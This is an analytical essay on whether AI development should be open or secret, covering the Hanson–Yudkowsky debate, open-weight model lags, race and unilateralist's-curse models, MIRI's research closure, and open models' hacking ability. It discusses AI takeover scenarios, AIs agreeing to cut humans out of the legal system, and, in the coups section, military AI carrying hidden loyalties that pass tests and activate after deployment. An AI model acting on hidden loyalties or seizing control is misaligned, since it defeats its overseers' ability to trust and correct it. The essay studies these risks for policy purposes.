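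He said that expectations could be self-fulfilling only in the steep landscape. This seems right about domination, because the decision to share determines whether anyone can dominate only if the landscape is steep. But Hanson was also worried about war, and a mistaken belief can lead to a ruinous war. If the landscape is smooth but governments think it is steep, they may still attack each other's projects.

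### Why Yudkowsky expected cliffs

Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on a mind's basic design, or architecture, and that good architecture came from a few deep insights. One team could have such an insight before anyone else. If the world already had more computing power than the new design needed, the team could use it immediately. If the result was a seed AI, it could then redesign itself.

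He also doubted that AI projects could share much even if they wanted to. Two AIs that each learned about apples would store what they had learned in different forms, so each would find it easier to learn from raw examples than to import the other's knowledge. The designs he had seen at AGI conferences were so different that he could hardly imagine moving knowledge between any two of them. Improvements would therefore stay with the AI that made them.

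Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards, and that people who insist on going their own way get left behind. He thought that an AI would need a huge amount of accumulated knowledge, which he called content, and that projects that shared content would beat those that didn't. He also thought the growth an AI would need to take over the world was not credible. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it about a million times better, but he considered that nowhere near enough and guessed that it would need sixty doublings.

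Yudkowsky's estimate was lower. He thought an AI that had reached the critical point might need to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold to develop nanotechnology, after which it could grow much further. Hanson's twenty insights would therefore be enough even at the top of this range. They disagreed about how much an AI needed to improve as well as how fast it could do so, and neither had good evidence about how much improvement was needed.

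Hanson and Yudkowsky each made a claim that fits poorly with the later success of large language models. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data fed into the right architecture, but developers have got remarkably far by training fairly general architectures on enormous amounts of text. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need little data and, at first, only a small group of programmers as teachers. The models that succeeded needed a large part of everything people have written, as Hanson's emphasis on content would suggest.

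### Sharing the winnings

On 5 December Hanson separated two questions that people tended to confuse. "Project friendliness" is about how the winners of a race treat the losers. "Product friendliness" is about whether the AIs cooperate with their creators or rebel. For the first problem, he suggested that rival projects merge, share information or buy shares in each other. He got the last idea from the board game *Imperial*, in which the players are bankers who can sometimes respond to an invasion by buying control of the invading country.

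Suppose the founders of two AI companies swap 40 per cent of their shares. If one company ends up worth $100 billion and the other nothing, the losing founders still have $40 billion. They have less reason to sabotage the winner, and both sides lose less by sharing research. But shares have value only while a court can make the company honour them, and a company that had become a singleton could ignore the courts and its shareholders. Cross-ownership is therefore a good remedy for ordinary inequality, but it fails in the case Yudkowsky feared unless the owners can keep control of the AI.

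Yudkowsky said that product friendliness was his main concern "without the tiniest trace of hesitation". He thought sharing would not solve it, because even if many AIs traded with each other and none got ahead, they might agree to cut slow and unproductive humans out of the legal system. Hanson replied that the AIs would need that system to keep the peace among themselves, so they would hesitate to damage it. Bostrom later sided with Yudkowsky, noting that competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species that once lived alongside them. And if openness led many developers to use the same code, their AIs might all have the same flaw.

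### The case for a good singleton

Yudkowsky feared a world without a singleton. If many powers could attack each other at any time, they would spend much of their wealth on defence. They would also race to seize the resources of space, a problem Hanson himself had written about. And someone could torture vast numbers of conscious minds inside a computer, with no one able to intervene. Yudkowsky thought any good future needed some way to rule this out everywhere. If AI turned out not to have cliffs, he was prepared to seek it by agreement, for instance through a constitution that citizens could change only by majority vote.

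Yudkowsky wanted a friendly AI to work out what humanity as a whole would choose on reflection and act on that, rather than on its programmers' political views. Hanson objected that this was still Yudkowsky's choice, and that many people would not be grateful to live under it. He did not rule out wanting a singleton if he could choose the kind, but he was wary of the war that might be needed to create one. He also admitted that if a ring of absolute power lay on a pedestal and somebody worse was about to take it, he would grab it, though he accepted that others might reasonably kill him before he got there.

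The two men's values were closer than their language suggests. Both would accept a good singleton, and both would probably prefer one that people had agreed to. But Yudkowsky compares a good singleton with endless rivalry, and a project that tries to build a good one may produce a bad one instead. Bostrom, who in 2005 thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, warned that surveillance and other security technology might let it last forever. A mistake about its values could then be impossible to correct.

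### Whether openness favours small groups

Bostrom argued in a 2017 paper that whether openness protects against capture by a small group depends on which resources are scarce. Openness gives outsiders the same code as insiders, and if everybody has the same algorithms, computing power matters more. Many people and countries own computers, anybody with money can buy more, and governments can control them to some extent. A small group is therefore unlikely to acquire most of the world's computing power, so openness makes it less likely that such a group will take control of the future. It also gives more influence to those who are already rich or powerful.

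The result changes if computing power is plentiful and only one last idea is missing. Bostrom suggests that in an open world, a team's chance of winning would be roughly proportional to its size, because every team already has the earlier discoveries and only needs to add the final one. In a closed world, the chance would rise faster than proportionally with size, because each team has to make all the earlier discoveries itself.

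Suppose one team has 1,000 researchers and a hundred teams have 10 each. If a team's chance in the closed world is proportional to the square of its size, the large team wins 99 per cent of the time. In the open world, where everything is published, chances are proportional to size itself. The small teams together have as many researchers as the large one, so the chance that one of them wins rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. The square is an arbitrary choice, but any rule that strongly favours size gives a similar result.

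Whether openness spreads power depends on whether hardware or insight is the bottleneck, and Bostrom thought in 2017 that nobody knew which it was. Training the strongest models has since become so expensive that a small team with a clever idea usually needs a rich partner, which suggests that computing power matters a great deal at present. A discovery that made training much cheaper could change this.

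### How large leads are now

Open-weight models provide some of the best evidence on how long a lead lasts, because they show when a capability becomes available to almost anyone. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. An earlier estimate from the research group Epoch AI also put the average lag at three months, and the gap in ability at roughly that between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

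Other measurements give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so the private tests are probably more reliable. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

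Open models used to lag further behind closed ones. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, Meta's open Llama 2 scored only 39.9 in 2023, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not close that gap until July 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly matched it by December, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. But the gap has not kept shrinking. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that it was smallest around January 2025.

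DeepSeek's release of R1 is a useful test of what happens to a large private discovery. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the details of the training to itself. About four months later DeepSeek published a method that gave comparable results, along with R1's weights. OpenAI's advantage did not last long enough for it to dominate, because rivals had learned from o1 that such a model was possible and could work out how to train one themselves.

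Projects have also found it much easier to share than Yudkowsky expected. Most leading language models are variations on one architecture, the transformer, which so far supports Hanson's prediction that AI would settle on common standards. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten open-weight designs from January and February 2026 and refers readers to one earlier article for many of their techniques. Five of the developers it covers released models between 12 and 17 February. Anyone who retrains an open-weight model gets what it has learned without having to translate it. A developer can also train a new model on an old one's answers, even if the two have different designs.

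All this suggests that AI has been smooth or steep so far. But the comparisons cover only released models, and OpenAI's internal model of September 2026 was stronger than anything it sold. If a company uses a model privately for six months before releasing it, and an open competitor appears three months after the release, the company's actual lead was nine months. Outsiders cannot check how long these private leads are.

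A lead measured in months can also become more valuable if progress speeds up. In the example above, where capability grows by 20 per cent a month, a developer three months ahead has a system about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubled every week, the same lead would make it about 8,000 times as capable. People directed the research behind the leads measured so far, but if AIs take over most of that work, the leading project may be able to do much more in three months than its rivals could do before. Yudkowsky worried about something close to this, and past cases of rivals catching up don't rule it out.

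*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training their models continuously on user feedback. A company with more users would get more feedback and could make a better model, which would attract more users. In 2008, Hanson listed this kind of cumulative advantage as a reason leads might grow. Publishing code would do little to reduce this advantage, because rivals would still lack the users.

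### War and coups

Some people have begun to describe AI in the way Hanson warned against. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" so that the free world can win the race to AGI. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. In his discussion of their proposal, *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that countries facing a rival's superintelligence might consider preventive action, even war, because waiting could leave them unable to act.

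Hanson could fairly say he predicted this. That doesn't show the states are wrong, since they would have the same fears if AI capabilities really did jump suddenly. But the threat of sabotage gives every state a reason to hide its best work, which leaves the others guessing how far it has got. Openness about capabilities could reassure them if the leader is less far ahead than they think. If the leader is further ahead, openness might provoke the sabotage.

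A group may not need a lead over the whole world to take power in one country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who stage a coup have always needed the help of others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do the work of those helpers. A head of state might replace them with AIs loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into military systems that would pass the army's tests and act on those loyalties only after the army had started using them. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill in strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power gradually.

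In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one project could outgrow everyone else, a question that now looks too narrow. If that is the danger, a three-month lead over foreign competitors seems reassuring. It is much less reassuring if an insider could seize power with only a few weeks of exclusive access, or with control of machines that the army already depends on. Davidson and his colleagues want AI projects to share their strongest systems with several independent parties and to have those systems checked for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy important systems from more than one supplier. None of these measures requires open weights. Publishing the weights would let more people look for a hidden loyalty, if they knew how to find one, but would not help citizens much against someone who already commanded an army of robots.

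## The danger of giving powerful AI to careless or malicious builders

Publishing an AGI would make it harder for one group to dominate everyone else, but it would also let careless and malicious people run it. That is the main safety argument for secrecy. People who made it in online discussions around 2010 and 2011 reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A nearly finished AGI is dangerous if somebody launches it before the safety work is complete.
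2. If its developers publish it, everyone with a copy and enough hardware can decide when to launch it.
3. Some of these people will see less danger than others, or care less about it, so they will launch sooner.
4. One bad launch could be a disaster for everybody.

The hastiest holder would therefore decide for the whole world, however careful the developers had been.

A malicious person in control of a powerful AI might rewrite its goals to suit himself, but an optimist who sincerely thought the AI was ready could do as much harm. One participant feared well-meaning people who make mistakes more than bad people, on the grounds that bad people would only want to rule the Earth for a while.

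The fourth premise makes AGI different from ordinary software. Someone who installs an unfinished word processor may lose his own documents, but everyone else can keep using the old version. An unfinished AGI threatens everyone only if it can do enormous damage before anyone stops it. A hard takeoff would make that likely. If AI improves gradually, other people may be able to contain a bad launch.

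Defenders of openness replied that users of open-source software can *fork* it, or copy the code and develop it separately. Programmers had recently created LibreOffice this way because they did not trust Oracle, which ran the original project. Opponents pointed out that having good software of your own doesn't stop somebody else's from harming you. The defenders answered that people with a good AI could foresee attacks and prepare for them, while people shut out of a closed AI would be helpless. This argument is close to Hibbard's hope in 2008 that good AIs would contain bad ones, and it depends just as much on defenders having enough time.

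One critic listed four conditions for a balance of power to protect people and estimated the chance of each: there is no hard takeoff (40 per cent), no bad organisation takes the shared code and adds secret improvements (20 per cent), competing AIs hold each other in check at every stage (5 per cent), and nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable (50 per cent). Multiplying these gives a 0.2 per cent chance of meeting all four. That is probably too low, because AIs are more likely to hold each other in check if there is no hard takeoff, but the chance can't be higher than the 5 per cent for the least likely condition.

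The critic's opponent agreed that some organisations would keep their code secret. He still thought openness would make it less likely that one of them got far ahead, and that it was worth having even if it worked imperfectly. This is a fair reply, since secrecy doesn't work perfectly either, but openness would still let whoever has the code and is in the greatest hurry launch the AI.

### The unilateralist's curse

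*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models this problem mathematically. In the model, several altruistic people can each take some action without the others' consent, and each estimates the action's value with some random error. If the action is actually harmful, most of them may see this, but the one who overrates it most will go ahead. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

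If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose 20 groups each hold a copy of an unsafe AGI, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly launching it. The chance that at least one launches it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if only one group held it. If the AGI were safe, having many holders would do no harm, because somebody would launch it and that would be the right decision.

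The figure of 64 per cent assumes that the holders judge independently and can't stop each other. Changing either assumption makes a large difference:

| Assumption about the 20 holders | Chance of at least one wrong launch |
|---|---|
| All judge independently | 64% |
| Four blocs of five, each bloc always agreeing | 19% |
| All 20 always agree | 5% |
| Independent, but the others stop half of all attempts | 40% |
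| Independent, but the others stop 95% of attempts | 5% |

Real holders would probably agree more often than chance, since they would have read the same research and run similar tests. But when they were wrong, many would be wrong together, leaving fewer people to stop a launch. Twenty holders would be as safe as one only if they were very good at policing one another.

Openness might also improve everyone's judgement, as Hibbard hoped, because more people would look for flaws. But openness would have to cut each holder's chance of error about twentyfold, to roughly 0.26 per cent, to bring the total risk back down to 5 per cent. A lone secret project could also be much more reckless than the average holder. Someone who thought the project had a better than 64 per cent chance of launching an unsafe AGI could accept this arithmetic and still prefer to publish.

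Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The people able to act could vote and abide by the result, or defer to existing laws. If they can't communicate, each could require stronger evidence before acting the more of them there are. These remedies work only if the people are well-meaning and know they are in such a situation, and a vote also requires them to find each other. Once developers have put an AGI on the internet, nobody knows who has it.

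The same reasoning applies to the decision to publish. According to Bostrom and colleagues, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. If 20 people inside an AGI project each have a 5 per cent chance of deciding that the world should have the code, there is a 64 per cent chance of a leak. Secrecy is therefore a safer policy for a small group than for a large one.

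Fear that others will build a dangerous technology can also lead people to help develop it themselves. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and this set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

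*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper by Bostrom and colleagues, highlights their admission that history does not clearly support discouraging people from acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Many scientific advances also came from people their contemporaries wanted to stop. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies were often too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone could have done some good.

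Past mavericks' mistakes may be a poor guide to the danger from powerful AI, because people could usually recover from them. A better comparison might be the few rabbits that Thomas Austin brought to Australia in 1859 to hunt. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and nobody could get rid of them.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

In December 2015 Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a nonprofit that then planned to share its work with everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether sharing it would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to do the same. He was more worried about a single AI far more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

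The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that Musk and Altman were worrying about the wrong person. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral will win a fair race because testing takes years. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, since the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries before he has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the AI on, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace of AI research. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, made much the same point in an internal email that Willison (2024) quotes.

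Alexander acknowledges that his case depends on a hard takeoff and a difficult control problem. He agrees that OpenAI's plan makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. He expected a hard takeoff partly because of evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. An AI might likewise go quickly from the level of a cow to far beyond humans, and tests on the early version might not show what the later one would do. So far AI has improved over years, and developers have been able to test many intermediate models, though a later jump is still possible.

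Alexander also thought openness would do little to stop a power-hungry owner. He argued that the government could break up a company that grew slowly, while an AI that could defeat the US military before anyone reacted would imply a hard takeoff, in which case publishing the research would arm Dr. Evil too. He did not consider an owner who takes over the government from within, the danger that Davidson and his colleagues later described. He also treated rule by one company as trivial next to extinction, but the choice also depends on how likely each outcome is. If publishing raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point but lowered the chance of permanent dictatorship by 30 points, someone who considered dictatorship a tenth as bad as extinction should publish.

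In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied that Dr. Amoral would not have the hardware. He expected the first human-level AI to need so much computing power that only a few institutions could run it. A project of that size would be hard to hide, and governments could stop it if the public strongly opposed secret AI. He also doubted that intelligence could grow explosively. Larger mammal brains have more connections per neuron as well as more neurons, so an AI with many more artificial neurons might need disproportionately more connections.

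The point about hardware considerably weakens the argument for secrecy. If three institutions can run an AGI and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly launching it, the chance that at least one does so is about 14 per cent. With 20 institutions, it is about 64 per cent. However, computers get cheaper while published code stays public, so the number of people who can run the AGI will grow. Hibbard's argument therefore depends on governments having learned to deal with such an AI by then.

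Hibbard also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good. His goodness is a premise of Alexander's story, but outsiders would have to take a real secret project at its word. Hibbard wanted the best developers to refuse to work on large secret projects, and he didn't mind if they became rich and famous by building transparent AI.

Much of the disagreement over secrecy depends on how simple AGI's design turns out to be, a point Goertzel raises in *Transparent AGI* (2016). If the design is fairly simple, anyone who "knows the trick" could build something far better than any earlier system. Goertzel grants that there is then a reasonable case for keeping the trick secret, if one trusts the group that has it. But he thinks the first powerful AGI is more likely to be a large combination of many different programs. A company would need years to develop it, and employees who changed jobs in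 the meantime would take its secrets with them. Such a system would also benefit from a large and varied community, since academics and hobbyists could perfect parts that no company cared about.

Goertzel therefore expected an open AGI to be better and safer than a closed one. He conceded that a nasty group would be more likely to get hold of an open AGI, but thought a closed one might be more likely to go wrong in the hands of decent people, or of people with narrow commercial or military aims. He did not claim his argument was conclusive. It is weakest if a system is complex but lacks one simple part, because anyone who found that part could add it to the published system and keep the result for themselves.

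Today's AI does not quite fit either of Goertzel's pictures. The basic design of a large language model is fairly simple and public, but training a strong one takes huge amounts of computing power, data and engineering. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Alexander writes that people who download a model today can use it but can't improve on it as a leading developer could. He says that he and other critics of OpenAI's plan had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak, so that anyone with an open model would have what the leading developers had. Hibbard was closer to the truth about hardware than Alexander had been.

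Once a developer has paid to train a complicated AI system, all of its complexity is in one set of weights, which people can copy almost as easily as a simple trick. This weakens Goertzel's argument that a complicated system is hard for outsiders to steal or use without its community.

### Research closure at MIRI

Yudkowsky continued to favour secrecy. His *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022) lists "research closure" among the things a project needs to build AGI safely. A project has closure if it can keep its discoveries to itself, so that less careful groups don't get them. This requires staff who accept that their best work may never be published, which is a lot to ask of researchers, who usually build their careers on publications.

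SIAI, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had adopted such a policy in 2018. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep those results private unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI was trying to understand how to build AI that reliably pursues the goals its designers choose. Soares thought that this research might accidentally help others build more powerful AI, and he used two comparisons to explain why he couldn't tell whether it would. MIRI's ideas might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds to control rounding errors but doesn't make computers any faster. In that case, MIRI should spread them widely. But publishing them might speed up AGI if they were more like probability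 theory. A programmer can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability theory, but researchers relied on it when they invented machine learning. Since it could take years to find out where an idea led, Soares wanted to be able to delay publication for a long time.

Soares also said that worrying about publication made researchers think less freely, because they avoided whole lines of thought when they hadn't yet worked out whether the results would be dangerous. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, people reported better and longer brainstorming. The new policy let researchers share ideas with colleagues first and consider the dangers later. Soares added that MIRI's half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and that explaining them took time.

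Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment was useful because others would learn what such a policy does. Ben Pace, commenting on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), thought closed research was very bad for outreach and building the field. Soares had accepted some of this harm because he thought plenty of other people were already doing outreach.

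Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares reported that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard, or MIRI had carried out the work badly. Most of MIRI's other research was still private by default. In 2023 the institute made policy and communications its priorities and began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI explained this change in a 2024 strategy update, which described candid public communication as a good default. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee wrote that the institute had made its research private years earlier for fear of speeding up superintelligence, but that this was not why it published no complete list of its work.

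Clark's experiment produced little data. Research this speculative often fails in public too, so the failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. But secrecy kept outsiders from helping to diagnose what had gone wrong, and others may repeat the work without knowing it has been tried. There is also little sign that secrecy prevented any harm. MIRI had been looking for an approach that did not depend on gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. The big advances since then have come from using gradient descent on a larger scale, so MIRI's unpublished ideas would probably have made little difference to them. The case for closure is stronger for a project whose methods work.

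### Hacking and biological weapons

Since 2025 open-weight models have become strong enough to test the argument on real software. In July 2026 two developers released models with hacking skills in very different ways. Anthropic let only a small number of enterprises use Mythos 5, reportedly the strongest model for such work, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). It wanted makers of critical infrastructure to find and fix flaws in their own software. Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within two weeks.

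British and American government testers examined K3 before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the best recent models. On a test of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, K3 scored 32 per cent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Forkast, 2026). But K3's safeguards failed to block requests for help with attacks, and anyone with the weights could run the model without Moonshot seeing what they did with it.

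Moonshot was more careful with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October. It said it had removed cyber-related data from the training material while keeping general coding skills. The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the restrictions. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability.

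The restrictions roughly doubled the model's failure rate. But K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor, so people who download it get a better hacking tool than Moonshot had previously released. General progress in coding seems to have outweighed the effect of the missing data. A group with its own hacking examples could train the model further and perhaps recover some of the lost ability.

Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including neglected old systems. In 2026, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter supporting open weights. As Alexander summarises it, supporters of open models believe that criminals will get such models anyway, so honest people need them for defence. This repeats the balance-of-power argument of 2010, but it is more convincing for hacking than for a hard takeoff, because one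 break-in doesn't end the world and a company that finds a flaw before criminals do can fix it.

With this kind of misuse, the chance of at least one bad actor matters less. If a thousand groups download a model and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of using it for a serious attack, the chance that at least one does so is over 99 per cent. Developers who publish a capable model should therefore expect somebody to misuse it, and need to ask how much damage one person can do with it, how many will try, and how much the same model helps their victims. Scores on hacking tests are mainly evidence about the first of these.

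Alexander is now neutral about open weights. He expects criminals to use them for hacking, possibly causing billions of dollars of damage, but thinks governments will react long before the internet collapses. Biological weapons worry him more. He notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events killed no one, and he expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks a small attack would alarm governments into banning dangerous models. But he admits that such attacks are rare and AI is advancing quickly, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning.

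Another difficulty with his plan to wait for a warning is that developers can't recall weights they have released. If a government banned open models after a small attack, it could stop companies from publishing stronger ones, but people would still have the copies they had downloaded. The plan works only if the models in circulation before the warning aren't capable of causing a catastrophe.

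## Whether openness makes developers race and cut safety

Openness can help careless developers, and it can also put pressure on careful ones. A developer that shares its algorithms helps its rivals catch up, so it has less time to make its own system safe before one of them finishes. In 2017, Bostrom described this as one of his main worries about openness.

When developers share their algorithms, more of them stay close to the front, and Bostrom argued that the leader might then be unable to pause. Suppose a necessary control method takes six months to build and test, and developers can start only once the rest of the AI works. A developer with a nine-month lead can do this work and still finish first. If openness has cut its lead to two months, a rival that skips the work will finish four months before it. Having many rivals close behind makes this worse because, as in the unilateralist's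 curse, only one of them has to skip the work. It also makes it harder for all the developers to agree to do it.

The leader might also be unable to use a safety measure that makes its AI less capable without losing its lead. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If AIs were doubling in speed every three months, a developer would need a lead of about 20 months to make up for the slowdown. With a lead that long, it could use the slow version until somebody found a better control method, or try to negotiate a worldwide ban on the unsafe version.

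Bostrom also thought openness would probably speed up AI development, leaving everyone less time to prepare. Safety researchers already publish most of their work, so further openness would help them less than other AI researchers. But he expected this effect to be fairly weak compared with that of the tighter race.

His argument shows only that a leader with a long lead *can* be careful. It might spend the time on making money instead.

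### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the problem with simple mathematics. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

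A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth almost *s* − Δ to that team, since this is its chance of building a safe AI. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It will stay behind if

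(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give this result.

If Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The other team has no reason to overtake, because it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, and letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the other team could have overtaken it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind.

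If the leader publishes its algorithms and its lead falls to 0.1, its safety level drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. But openness might also make the teams trust each other more, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. If sharing halved both the lead and the enmity, the risk would stay at 60 per cent. In this model, openness raises the risk only if it shrinks the lead by a larger proportion than it shrinks the enmity. That seems likely when companies share code with competitors who would take it anyway, and less likely when two governments exchange research as part of a settlement.

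### Why it can be safer to know less

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the danger depends on what the teams know. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
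|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is always lowest when teams don't know even their own capability. A team that knows it is weak expects to lose unless it cuts safety, but a team that doesn't know has less reason to cut it, because it might have won anyway.

The last two columns are harder to compare. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, but they can win only against weak rivals. When teams know each other's capability, two strong teams will also take big risks if they are close in capability. The third row of the table is an exception to the abstract's unqualified claim that more knowledge means more danger. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that open information can be safer than private information when enmity and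 μ are both low.

This gives less support to secrecy than it seems to. Secrecy can't produce the safest case, because a secret project still knows how capable its own systems are. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that case, because the researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Developers now test their models constantly and must know much better where they stand. Keeping results private can at best move the race from the table's last column to the one before it. That change lowers the risk by at most nine percentage points, and in one row it raises the risk by 14. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which makes agreements harder to reach.

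Withholding algorithms works differently, because it preserves the lead itself. It may also limit the number of competitors. In the third row, when every team's capability is known, the risk rises from 42 per cent with two teams to 67 per cent with five. Someone who accepts the model could therefore want developers to hide their methods but publish how capable their systems are.

### Adding luck

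In this model the team with the highest score always wins, although real research involves a lot of luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied a version with two states in which the weaker competitor sometimes wins. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

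The number *m* measures how *decisive* the race is. A state with a score advantage of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6, and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck stops affecting the outcome and the leader's safety level is again Δ/*e*.

Luck makes the race safer over most of the range that Emery-Xu and colleagues studied, because cutting safety then does little to improve a state's chances of winning. Luck also changes the effect of information. Two states that learn each other's capability may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. When luck matters a lot, even close competitors gain little from cutting safety, so open information is safer overall. In one plotted case with high enmity, open information became more dangerous than private information only when *m* was above about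 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as the goal gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and it worried less about safety. It would therefore be best to be open about progress early on and keep it secret near the end. They also expect a race to be more decisive if the new technology is an improved version of an existing one, as most of today's AI models are. The AI race may therefore already have reached the stage at which they think publishing progress is dangerous, but nobody has measured how decisive it is.

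They also considered a race in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for instance by running a dangerous test before the race is over. This makes the race more dangerous, because each side bears the full burden of being careful but gets only part of the benefit. This assumption is probably more realistic for AI, since a developer's experiments can go wrong whether or not it finishes first.

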